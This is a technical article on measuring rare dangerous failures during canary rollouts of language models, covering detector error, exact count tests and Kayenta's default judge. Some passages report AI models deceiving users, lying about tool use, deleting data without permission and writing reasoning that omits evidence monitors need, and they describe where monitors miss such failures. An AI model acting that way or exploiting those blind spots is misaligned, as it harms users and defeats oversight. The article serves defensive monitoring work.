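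User reports are a good source of examples of severe failures but a poor basis for estimating how often such failures occur. OpenAI tests its models' accuracy on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and warns that these are not representative of traffic. Users also seldom report harmful responses that they like, and many liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### How missed failures lengthen the canary

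Suppose the new version fails in a fraction p of conversations and the detector flags a share s of the real failures (its sensitivity). A conversation then produces a correctly flagged failure with probability p × s. This replaces p in the power formula, so 95% power takes about 3/(p × s) conversations. In the running example, the 1% canary needs the following times to reach that power.

| Sensitivity | Days for 95% power | Power after 30 days |
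|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 95% |
| 90% | 33 | 93% |
| 50% | 60 | 78% |
| 20% | 150 | 45% |

Sensitivities near the bottom of the table do occur. In another batch, the gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught two of nine recurring defects (22%), but with so few defects the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%.

Missed failures also make a canary without flags weaker evidence of safety. If the sensitivity is s, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). At 50% sensitivity, 30 days without a flag are compatible with up to 20 dangerous answers a day after full release, instead of 10.

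More traffic makes up for missed failures only if the detector misses them at random. If it misses half of the dangerous answers because they are in languages it cannot process, a longer canary will catch more failures in other languages but still none in those languages.

### Why almost all flags are false

The false positive rate, e, is the share of safe conversations that the detector flags. Even a low rate matters, because nearly all conversations are safe. Suppose the example service has a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average, one day of the canary produces:

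real flags = 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.09

false flags = 99,999.9 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The share of flags that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

Here it is 0.09%, or about one flag in 1,100. An operator who halted the release at the first flag would stop even a harmless version after about 14 minutes on average.

The same detector would work well for a more common failure. If one conversation in 1,000 failed, a day's canary would produce 90 real flags and 100 false ones, so 47% would be real. For a one-in-a-million failure, half of the flags would be real only if the detector flagged fewer than one safe conversation in a million.

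OpenAI describes the same problem in its work on users in distress, where it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which every alert at a monitor's highest severity level so far has been a false positive, apart from those for synthetic cases that OpenAI made to test the monitor. The monitor is a model that checks OpenAI's coding agents for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting a user's data without permission, and rates each case from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 4 means that the action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

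### Correcting a flag rate for detector error

An operator who knows s and e can work back from the share of conversations flagged to the share that really failed. Real failures contribute ps to the flag rate, q, and safe conversations contribute (1 − p)e:

q = ps + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (s − e)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for models used as graders. The operator estimates s and e by running the detector on a calibration set of examples that people have labelled.

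*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a study of peer reviews, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether items from two reviewers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and mislabelled 3 of the 94 others as similar. Its sensitivity was therefore 87.1% and its false positive rate 3.2%. If it labelled 10% of a large set as similar, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or 8.1%.

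When the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gives a negative share, which the study replaces with zero. The 3.2% is an estimate of the false positive rate based on three false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7% and 9%.

The correction is too imprecise to measure the one-in-a-million failure. The canary produces about 100 false flags a day, and that number varies by about ten by chance. On a day with 110 flags, the corrected failure rate is 111 in a million, which is 111 times the true rate. On a day with 90 flags, it is negative. The canary would have to serve a billion conversations, which would take 27 years, to reduce random variation in the rate of false flags to about one in a million. The operator would also need about a billion labelled safe conversations to measure the false positive rate that precisely.

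Weak detectors are a problem at any failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when s and e are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. The correction also cannot help when a detector flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that their gate's flag rate of zero did not indicate the number of defects.

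For rare failures, it is better to have people check every flag, which removes false positives from the count. The estimated failure rate is then the number of confirmed failures divided by n × s, the number of conversations times the detector's sensitivity. If reviewers confirm two failures among the flags from 3 million conversations, and the detector has 90% sensitivity, the estimate is 0.74 failures per million conversations.

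### Review in stages

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading the canary's 100,000 daily conversations would take more than 8,000 hours, while checking the 100 that are flagged would take about eight. But because so few flags are real, the reviewer would spend about 93 hours checking flags for each real failure found.

The operator can reduce this work by placing a slower, more expensive model between the detector and the reviewer. Suppose this model forwards 95% of the real failures it receives and 2% of the false flags.

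| What people read | Conversations per day in the canary | Hours per day in the canary | Hours per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 8,300 | 830,000 |
| All flags | 100 | 8.3 | 830 |
| Flags that the extra model passes on | 2 | 0.2 | 17 |

The extra stage lowers the overall sensitivity to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the canary needs 35 days for 95% power instead of 33. Two more days is a small delay for a fiftyfold cut in human work. However, the saving depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the cheap detector wrongly flags a fictional story about poisoning, the expensive one may flag it too, and more false flags will reach the reviewer.

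Each stage also adds to the detection lag, the time between a failure and the decision to halt the rollout. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor flagged misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. If reviewers check flags only once a day, the new version may serve another day's traffic before a reviewer sees the flag.

OpenAI reviews its coding agents in stages, and when it released GPT-5.5, human reviewers mainly read the cases that a monitor had rated 3 or 4. They would usually miss a severe failure rated 2. ChatGPT's filters have had a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the filters failed to block harmful content, the classifier had usually underestimated its severity.

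Lowering the threshold for review quickly adds to the number of tasks a team has to read. When OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the monitor rated 34 at level 3 and none at level 4. It rated 13.6% of the tasks, or about 7,400, at level 1 or 2. A team that read those too would have more than 200 times as many tasks to read. OpenAI has been developing further automated stages to pick out the unusual cases among the lower ratings.

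### How well an operator can know the sensitivity

All these calculations require a value for s, and measuring it requires known failures. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of failures, the operator needs to test it on 29 known failures, and it has to catch every one. Showing that it catches at least 99% requires 299 known failures, again with no misses.

Collecting 29 natural failures at a rate of one in a million takes 29 million conversations on average, or 290 days of canary traffic. Someone would also have to find them without the detector, because if the set contained only failures it had flagged, its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations hardly helps, because at 90% sensitivity only one in 10 million of them contains a failure.

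OpenAI tested its own monitor on too few severe transcripts to measure its miss rate precisely. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts from internal use that it had labelled as severity 3, and 97.6% of the runs gave a rating of 3 or higher. Repeated runs on one transcript provide little evidence of how the monitor would rate a different one, so the effective sample size is about 21. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate would be 13%.

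Developers can write artificial failures to get more test cases, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. OpenAI's monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the cases in two artificial test sets. On 63 real transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline for severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

New kinds of failure are even harder to recognise. To simulate them, OpenAI removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on cases from that category. It still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. If human review starts at 3, the sensitivity to an unfamiliar severe failure could therefore be below 50%, in which case the canary would need more than twice the traffic it would need if every such failure were recognised.

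Comparing a detector with human reports is only a partial test of what it can catch. According to AINews, OpenAI's internal monitor found every incident employees had reported, and others they had not. But employees probably report the most obvious incidents, and the comparison leaves out any failure that both they and the monitor missed.

### What developers measure in live traffic

To measure the rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an automated grader. It checked the final answer in each sampled conversation for each kind of misbehaviour. The published rates are the shares of answers it flagged, with no correction for its mistakes. Those mistakes could matter a great deal for the rarest categories. If GPT-5 Thinking wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 22,000 as extremist, those errors alone would account for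 the whole extremism rate reported for GPT-5.4, 4.6 per 100,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports both how often a monitor flagged deception and how accurate the monitor was. The monitor, which read the models' reasoning, flagged about 4.8% of answers from OpenAI's o3 and 2.1% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal test set, it had 81% precision and 84% sensitivity. If both figures also held in live traffic, the corrected rate for GPT-5 Thinking would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or 2.0%.

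Precision depends on how common deception is, so precision measured on a test set applies to live traffic only if both contain similar shares of deceptive answers. With a false positive rate of 1%, for example, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the true deception rate at 1.3% for GPT-5 Thinking and leave o3's almost unchanged at 4.6%. The apparent improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking would then be more than threefold instead of about twofold.

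The data in the GPT-5.5 card also allow a rough correction for failures the monitor missed. In a test that reran internal coding work, the monitor rated 0.01% of cases as severity 3. If the real failures resembled the 21 clear transcripts, the monitor would have missed very few. If they were of an unfamiliar kind, the true rate could be more than twice the measured one, before allowing for false positives.

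Some published figures describe users' behaviour rather than the model's. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

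Reviewers can use such estimates to decide where to look. If the example service had the same rate and averaged ten messages per conversation, a day's canary would contain about 500 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. Five or six people could review them all. This would help them find dangerous answers to suicidal users, but not dangerous answers in ordinary conversations.

Graders often need to read the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. For example, Williams and colleagues track fabricated facts, cases in which the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Graders cannot detect this from the answer alone. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, graded new answers to old public conversations with and without the reasoning. Without it, the average error in predicting live rates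 of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left out the evidence that a monitor needs. This is a particular problem for a canary because it compares two versions. Suppose both versions fail equally often, but the detector catches 84% of the old version's failures and only 60% of the new one's. The new version will appear to fail 29% less often. To avoid this error, the operator has to measure the detector's sensitivity separately on each version.

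### Privacy limits

Privacy rules and settings make some conversations unavailable. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files because of technical limits.

Each exclusion reduces the canary's useful exposure. If the example service could examine only 60% of its canary conversations and its detector had 90% sensitivity, it would need 30 / (0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 56 days for 95% power. The conversations it could not examine might also be riskier than the rest, since people may prefer a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions.

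Removing identifying details to protect users' privacy can also affect the grading. OpenAI does this before analysing conversations, and in the GPT-5.5 card it suspects that the removal makes some answers look like fabricated facts when they are not. It also suspects that the effect may differ between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which could create a false difference between the two versions.

Automated monitoring can cover more traffic than human reviewers. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll note that AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, so an outside evaluator who doubts a published rate cannot relabel the same conversations.

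## Telling a worse version from the normal failure rate

Halting the rollout after one confirmed failure works only if the old version never fails in the same way. Suppose the old version gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000. A new version with the same failure rate will give an average of one such answer a day on a 1% canary, and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on the first day. An operator who halted at the first failure would therefore reject most such releases within a day. Instead, the operator has to show that the canary fails more often than the control, which takes much more traffic than seeing one failure.

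### How much traffic a comparison needs

The simplest comparison gives the canary and the control (the two "arms" of the test) the same number of conversations, n, and subtracts one failure rate from the other. Each arm needs approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old version's failure rate, and p₁ is the higher rate that the operator wants to detect in the new one. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference, and z_α is the number of standard errors by which the canary's failure rate has to exceed the control's to raise an alarm. For a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new version is worse, a 5% false alarm rate gives z_α = 1.645. The value of z_β depends on the power the operator wants, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

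To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the calculation is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 1.9 million

The example service's 1% canary takes 19 days to serve that many conversations. By then, the control should have had about 19 failures and the canary about 37.

Bigger increases in the failure rate are much easier to detect. StatTools, an online statistics reference, publishes sample sizes for an exact test with the same power and false alarm rate. The traffic needed is inversely proportional to the failure rates, so these figures can be scaled to an old rate of 1 in 100,000.

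| New version's rate, per 100,000 | Conversations per arm (formula) | Conversations per arm (exact test) | Days at a 1% share (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.2 million | 6.5 million | 65 |
| 2 | 1.9 million | 2.0 million | 20 |
| 3 | 620,000 | 680,000 | 7 |
| 5 | 230,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 84,000 | 91,000 | 0.9 |

For a failure that doubles from one to two in a million, every figure in the second row is ten times larger, and the canary would have to run for more than six months. Common failures take far fewer conversations to detect. GPT-5.4's lies about tool use rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers, and a canary could detect that rise with about 8,300 conversations, or two hours of traffic, assuming one answer per conversation.

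All these figures are for an operator who tests once, at a time chosen in advance. Checking every day and stopping at the first significant result produces more false alarms, unless the operator uses a sequential test.

### An exact test for small counts

The formula assumes failure counts follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few failures. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Gu, Ng and colleagues) describes an exact alternative that dates from 1939. This test takes the total number of failures in both arms as given and calculates how many would fall in the canary by chance.

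If the arms are equal in size and the versions equally safe, each failure independently has a 50% chance of coming from the canary. The chance that four failures all come from the canary is 1/16, or 6.3%, and the chance that five do is 1/32, or 3.1%. The smallest significant result in a one-sided 5% test is therefore five failures in the canary and none in the control arm.

| Failures in the control | Failures needed in an equal-sized canary | Probability of a result at least this extreme by chance |
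|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 13 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.9% |

The same reasoning works for unequal arms. If the canary receives a share q of the conversations being compared, and x of the k failures occur in it, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) is

p-value = Σ C(k, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i failures from k.

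The test needs only the failures and the traffic split, not a count of successful conversations. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022) shows that the test remains valid when failure rates and traffic vary over the day, as long as they vary in the same proportion for both versions, because the chance that the next failure comes from the canary then depends only on the split and the ratio of the two failure rates. A streaming company used a sequential form of the test on a canary, counting successful playback starts instead of failures. In less than a second, it detected a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

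Rare failures take much longer to detect. Suppose the old version never gives the dangerous answer and the new one gives it once in a million conversations. If a single failure were enough to halt the rollout, the canary would reach 80% power in 16 days. If halting required five failures from the new version and none from the old, reaching the same power would take 67 days.

Part of the delay arises because the test is conservative. Failures come in whole numbers, so the test can rarely have a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, and Gu and colleagues found that its actual rate was always lower. The gap is large when failures are few. If both versions average one failure during the canary, the test raises a false alarm in only about 0.14% of canaries. A common correction, the mid-p value, adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. With four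 failures to none, the mid-p value is 3.1%, which is low enough for an alarm. In the simulations, the mid-p test's false alarm rate stayed much closer to 5%.

Both versions of the test also assume that failures are independent. If one user causes all five by repeating the same request, the operator has seen only one incident.

### How large the control should be

The control serves the old version, so enlarging it exposes nobody to the new one. A larger control also gives a more precise estimate of the normal failure rate, which reduces the traffic that the canary needs. The table shows this reduction for a doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, using one of Gu and colleagues' formulas for unequal arms.

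| Size of the control | Conversations the canary needs | Days at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the canary | 1.9 million | 19 |
| 5 times the canary | 1.0 million | 10 |
| 10 times the canary | 0.9 million | 9 |
| All other traffic (99 times) | 0.8 million | 8 |

The benefit is even larger for a failure that the old version never has. If all other traffic serves as the control and the versions are equally safe, a failure has only a 1% chance of occurring in the canary. One failure in the canary and none in the control is therefore significant at the 5% level. With arms of equal size, it would take five failures in the canary and none in the control to reach that level.

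Despite this, the standard advice for automated canaries is to use a small control. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide for the deployment tool that includes Kayenta, recommends a "baseline", a fresh copy of the old version with the same start time, size and type of traffic as the canary. Servers that have run for weeks have full caches and different memory use, so they may respond faster than a new canary even if the new version is just as good. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, add that the system may distribute requests differently among the existing servers. Netflix presented such a layout at QCon New York (2015), with 88 servers running the old version as usual, six running the canary and six the control.

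These differences strongly affect latency but probably affect dangerous answers less, since a full cache does not usually change what a model writes. They may still have a small effect on answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests are in the same batch, even with random sampling turned off.

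Differences between canary users and other users are a greater risk. The rest of the traffic is a good control if the router assigns users to the canary at random, but a poor one, however large, if the canary serves only volunteers or one country.

The operator also has to look for failures in the control as carefully as in the canary, or the new version will look worse than it is. With the detector from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations, a control of 9.9 million conversations a day produces about 9,900 false flags. At five minutes each, checking them by hand would take 825 hours a day, compared with about eight for a control the same size as the canary.

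A control five times the size of the canary, started at the same time on the same kind of servers, is a reasonable compromise for severe failures. It achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in canary traffic and keeps the machines comparable.

The operator can test a control of any size by running the old version as both canary and control. An analysis with a 5% false alarm rate should fail about one in 20 of these "A-A tests", although Davidovich and Chamley say the analysis should always pass. The operator therefore needs many runs to tell whether the false alarm rate is higher than intended.

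In principle, the best control is to have both versions answer the same conversations. Shadow traffic allows this, but a live canary does not, because each user receives only one answer. Kübler and colleagues discard the prompts on which both versions succeed or both fail, and apply the coin-toss test to the rest. If each version is right about half the time and the two disagree on 10% of prompts, pairing reduces the variance of the measured difference to about a fifth of its unpaired value. For rare failures, pairing hardly helps unless the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

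### Showing that a version is no worse

A canary may show no significant difference because it was too small. Suppose the canary and an equal-sized control each have one failure on the first day. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a new version that fails 38 times as often as the old one.

To show that the new version is acceptable, the operator needs a non-inferiority test. The operator first sets a margin, the largest tolerable increase in the failure rate. The test assumes that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and the operator releases it only if the data reject this assumption. Equivalently, the whole confidence interval for the difference or ratio of the failure rates must lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

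If the margin is a doubling of the failure rate, the new version passes only when the one-sided 95% upper limit on the ratio of its failure rate to the old version's is below 2. With 20 failures in each arm, the limit is about 1.8, so the new version passes. With only one failure in each arm, the limit is 38, so it does not pass.

Ruling out a doubling of the failure rate takes more traffic than detecting one. If both versions fail once in 100,000 conversations, an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling requires about 2.7 million conversations per arm, or 27 days on the 1% canary. Ruling out a 10% increase would require 136 million per arm, or 3.7 years.

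The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, requires drug companies to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and says no single rule covers every situation. The same applies to margins for severe failures. In the example, a margin that lets the failure rate double would allow almost 100 extra dangerous answers a day after full release. When neither version has failed, the data put no limit on the ratio of their failure rates, so the operator has to state the margin as an absolute rate. By the rule of three, ruling out an increase of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 conversations without a failure.

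An alarm that requires a minimum difference can also miss a severe failure. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes tests for AI agents, reports a regression only if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and at least a set size. This avoids alarms over trivial changes. But if the minimum were one percentage point, the test would never report a new failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

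### Testing many kinds of failure

False alarms add up across kinds of failure just as they do across ordinary metrics. With 20 independent tests, each with a false alarm rate close to 5%, a harmless version has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a threshold of 0.25%.

With 1.9 million conversations per arm, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The correction cuts that chance to 37%. Getting back to 80% takes 4 million conversations per arm, which means running the canary for 40 days instead of 19. If the arms are equal in size and the control has no failures, the exact test raises an alarm only when the canary has at least nine failures, compared with five without the correction.

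Testing the total number of failures avoids the correction for multiple tests but can hide a change in one kind of failure. Suppose ten kinds each occur once in 100,000 conversations, and one of them doubles. The total rises by 10%, and detecting that takes 13 million conversations per arm. Testing each kind separately, with corrected significance levels, takes 3.5 million. If all ten kinds double, however, testing the total takes fewer than 200,000.

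Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a new version has to pass every test, extra tests make it harder for a good version to pass but do not make a wrong release more likely, so α needs no correction (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). If an equally safe version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Raising that to at least 80% requires a 98% chance of passing each test. In the example where the margin is a doubling of the failure rate, this lengthens the canary from 27 days to 62.

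Spotify releases a change only if at least one metric that it should improve is significantly better and every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test. No metric may be significantly worse, and the experiment must pass checks on its own quality, such as whether the traffic split matches the plan. Schultzberg and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction to the tests for worsening and the quality checks.

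For severe failures, there is a good case against correcting so strictly. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, told a meeting on drug regulation that adjusting for multiple tests is counterproductive when the tests serve to flag possible safety risks. This makes sense if a flag leads to an investigation, because a false one wastes some staff time. If every flag triggers an automatic rollback, the operator could divide the total α unevenly, giving most of it to the severe failures. Dropping weakly relevant metrics also helps, as Davidovič and Beyer found at Google.

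### Choosing the false alarm rate by cost

The conventional 5% has no special connection with the costs of releasing software. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the α that minimises the average of the two error rates, weighted by the cost of each error. Their method can also take account of how likely the new version is to be worse. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* uses the same ingredients, which for a canary give

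expected cost = (1 − P) × α × (cost of a needless rollback) + P × β × (cost of a missed failure)

where P is the probability that the new version is worse, and β is the probability of missing it, or 1 minus the power.

Suppose the canary and an equal-sized control have each served a million conversations, which takes ten days, and 10% of new versions double a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The best α then depends heavily on how harmful a missed worse version is relative to a false alarm.

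| Cost of a missed failure, relative to a needless rollback | Best α | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 39% |
| 10 | 20% | 83% |
| 100 | 66% | 99% |

At the conventional 5% significance level, the power is 57%. That level would halt too few releases if a missed failure did ten times as much harm as a needless rollback. The ratio may be even higher for severe failures, since each day after full release would bring 100 extra dangerous answers.

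Frequent false alarms also lead engineers to ignore real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which Google's engineers disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version.

Repeated attempts are another reason for caution. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg, 2017) uses results from eBay to suggest that a 5% threshold may be too strict for deciding which new features to adopt, but adds that the strictness may compensate for teams that keep testing variants of a feature until one passes. Canaries are similarly vulnerable to retries. If a canary test has 80% power and an engineer resubmits the same bad version after each failure, that version has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts.

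In the last row of the table, the operator would reject two-thirds of harmless versions, which suggests that the canary has not collected enough data for a decision. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) treats gathering more data as a third option alongside accepting and rejecting a change. It calculates the highest cost at which more data would still be worthwhile, using the worst case instead of an assumed probability that the change is harmful. In this framework, the right α depends on the cost and precision of the extra evidence.

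They assume that the loss from waiting does not depend on the effect of the change. This is not quite true of a canary, because a worse version harms more people the longer it runs. In the example, though, a 1% canary with a doubled failure rate gives only one extra dangerous answer a day.

With four times as much data, the best α in the last row falls from 66% to 12%, and the power rises above 99%. The expected loss falls by about half the loss from a needless rollback, but thirty more days of canarying could easily cause a larger loss than that. The operator could instead raise the shares of the canary and the control to 4% each and collect the same amount of data in the original ten days. If the new version were worse, the canary would then give about 40 extra dangerous answers instead of ten, but a full release would give that many in less than half a day.

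## How Kayenta reaches its verdict and what it misses

The tests in the previous section count individual failures. Many deployment tools instead compare summaries from a monitoring system, such as errors per minute. Kayenta works this way, and with its default settings it can pass a new version even after a detector has found a dangerous answer in the canary.

Google and Netflix released Kayenta in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). It grew out of Netflix's internal automated canary analysis system, ACA, which its developers say almost everyone at the company already used (LaunchDarkly, *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*). *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a typical setup with three servers for the canary, three for the baseline and a small share of traffic, such as 1%. Kayenta fetches the metrics the operator has chosen, and a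 component called the judge compares them and returns a score from 0 to 100.

### What the judge compares

For each metric, the judge receives one list of numbers from the canary and one from the baseline. It does not receive individual conversations. In a one-hour canary with one value per minute, each list has 60 values. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 values per metric and suggests starting with a three-hour canary that the judge scores in three one-hour runs.

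In the running example, a 1% canary serves about 69 conversations a minute. If a detector exported the number of dangerous answers per minute as a metric, the judge would compare two lists of almost all zeros. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains how the default judge handles such lists.

Kayenta's judge first handles missing values. Some monitoring systems record nothing when nothing happens, so a minute without errors appears as a gap instead of a zero. By default, the judge removes these gaps. If the old version had no errors, this leaves it with no data, and the judge normally labels the metric "Nodata" and leaves it out of the score. The comparison can therefore exclude a failure that only the new version has.

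Operators can prevent this. Kayenta's *Canary Config* recommends a setting that replaces gaps with zeros for metrics such as error counts. Another setting counts a metric as failed if its data are missing, which helps when a detector breaks and stops reporting.

The judge keeps outliers by default but can be set to remove them. It then discards any value that exceeds both the 99th percentile and the upper quartile plus three times the interquartile range. For example, if the lower and upper quartiles of a latency metric are 50 and 100 milliseconds, the second limit is 100 + 3 × 50 = 250 milliseconds.

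For a list with 59 zeros and a single 1, both quartiles are zero, so the second limit is zero too. Whether the 1 is kept depends on how the software calculates the 99th percentile. One common method sets the percentile at the largest value, which keeps the 1. Another interpolates between the two largest values and gets 0.41, which removes the 1. With 180 values and a single 1, both methods remove it. According to Spinnaker, the judge calculates its summary statistics after this step, so an engineer who looked up the canary's maximum could find a zero. Operators should leave outlier removal off for severe failures.

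### The Mann-Whitney test

The judge compares the lists using the Mann-Whitney U test, which SciPy's *mannwhitneyu* documentation describes as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Unlike many tests, it does not assume that the values follow a bell curve.

Suppose the baseline's response times over four minutes are 2, 3, 5 and 6 seconds, and the canary's are 4, 7, 8 and 9 seconds. Pairing each canary value with each baseline value gives 16 pairs. The canary's 4 is higher than two of the baseline values, and its 7, 8 and 9 are each higher than all four. The canary is therefore slower in 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs, and this total is U. A tied pair would add half to U. If the versions were equally fast, U would average 8.

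There are 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into two groups of four, and four of them give a U of 14 or more. The probability of getting a result at least this extreme by chance is 4/70, or 5.7%, in one direction and 11.4% in either direction. With four values per version, the test cannot reach the judge's 98% confidence level, even if every canary value is higher than every baseline value.

The test uses only the order of the values. If the canary's 9 seconds became 900, U would still be 14. This is useful for latency, where one extremely slow minute may mean little, but it discards important information about severe failures. When the baseline is all zeros, a minute with 50 dangerous answers counts no more than a minute with one.

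The judge also estimates how far the canary's values have shifted, using the median of all the differences between canary and baseline values (the Hodges–Lehmann estimate). In the example, there are 16 differences and their median is 3 seconds. LIMSWiki's *Mann-Whitney U test* explains how this estimate relates to the test. The judge then calculates a 98% confidence interval for the shift.

### The tolerance band and the effect-size gate

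A metric fails only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band around zero. The band extends in each direction by a quarter of the estimated shift, so an estimate of 3 seconds gives a band from −0.75 to 0.75 seconds.

This makes the judge's test stricter than an ordinary test at 98% confidence. If the interval extends a distance h on each side of the estimate, its lower limit is above the band only when the estimate is greater than h/0.75, or about 1.33h. The shift therefore has to be a third larger than statistical significance alone would require. For roughly bell-shaped data, this is equivalent to raising the confidence level from 98% to about 99.8%.

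With 60 independent values per version, the judge would have about 80% power to detect a shift of three-quarters of the normal minute-to-minute variation. For example, if average response time normally varies by 0.2 seconds, the judge would usually detect a rise of 0.15 seconds. Values from successive minutes are often similar, so 60 of them provide less information than this calculation assumes.

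If a metric shifts significantly, the judge then checks whether the effect size is large enough to count. By default, it divides the canary's mean by the baseline's and compares the ratio with a limit that the operator sets. The default limit is 1.0, so any significant increase counts. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the limit is 1.2 and latency rises by 23%, but the canary passes because the data are too noisy for the interval to lie entirely outside the band.

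If the baseline's mean is zero, the ratio is undefined and the judge skips the gate. For error counts, where zeros are common, Spinnaker instead recommends measuring the proportion of pairs in which the canary's value is higher. Either measure affects the verdict only if the metric has already shown a significant shift.

### Rare failures in a list of zeros

Suppose the old version never gives a dangerous answer, a perfect detector reports every dangerous answer from the new one, and the operator has told Kayenta to treat gaps as zeros. Over an hour, k of the canary's 60 values are above zero. Each of those values is higher than all 60 baseline values, and every other pair is a tie. U is therefore

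U = 60k + ½ × 60 × (60 − k) = 1,800 + 30k

If the versions were equally safe, U would average 1,800. With five failing minutes, U is 150 higher, which is 2.27 standard deviations after a correction for ties. With six, it is 180 higher, or 2.50 standard deviations. The 98% level requires 2.33, so the plain test first detects a difference at six failing minutes. This calculation uses a bell-curve approximation. In an exact calculation, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 2.7% for six failing minutes, which is above the 2% limit, so seven are needed.

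The default judge needs far more failing minutes, because its rule depends on the interval for the shift. The interval's lower limit is approximately the 1,357th smallest of the 3,600 differences between canary and baseline values. With six failing minutes, 3,240 of the differences are zero, so both ends of the interval are zero and the metric passes. The lower limit rises above zero only when at least 38 of the 60 minutes contain a failure.

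The tolerance band does not change this number. With fewer than 30 failing minutes, the estimated shift is zero and the band has no width. If each failing minute contains one failure, the lower limit jumps from 0 to 1 at 38 failing minutes, beyond the band's edge at 0.25.

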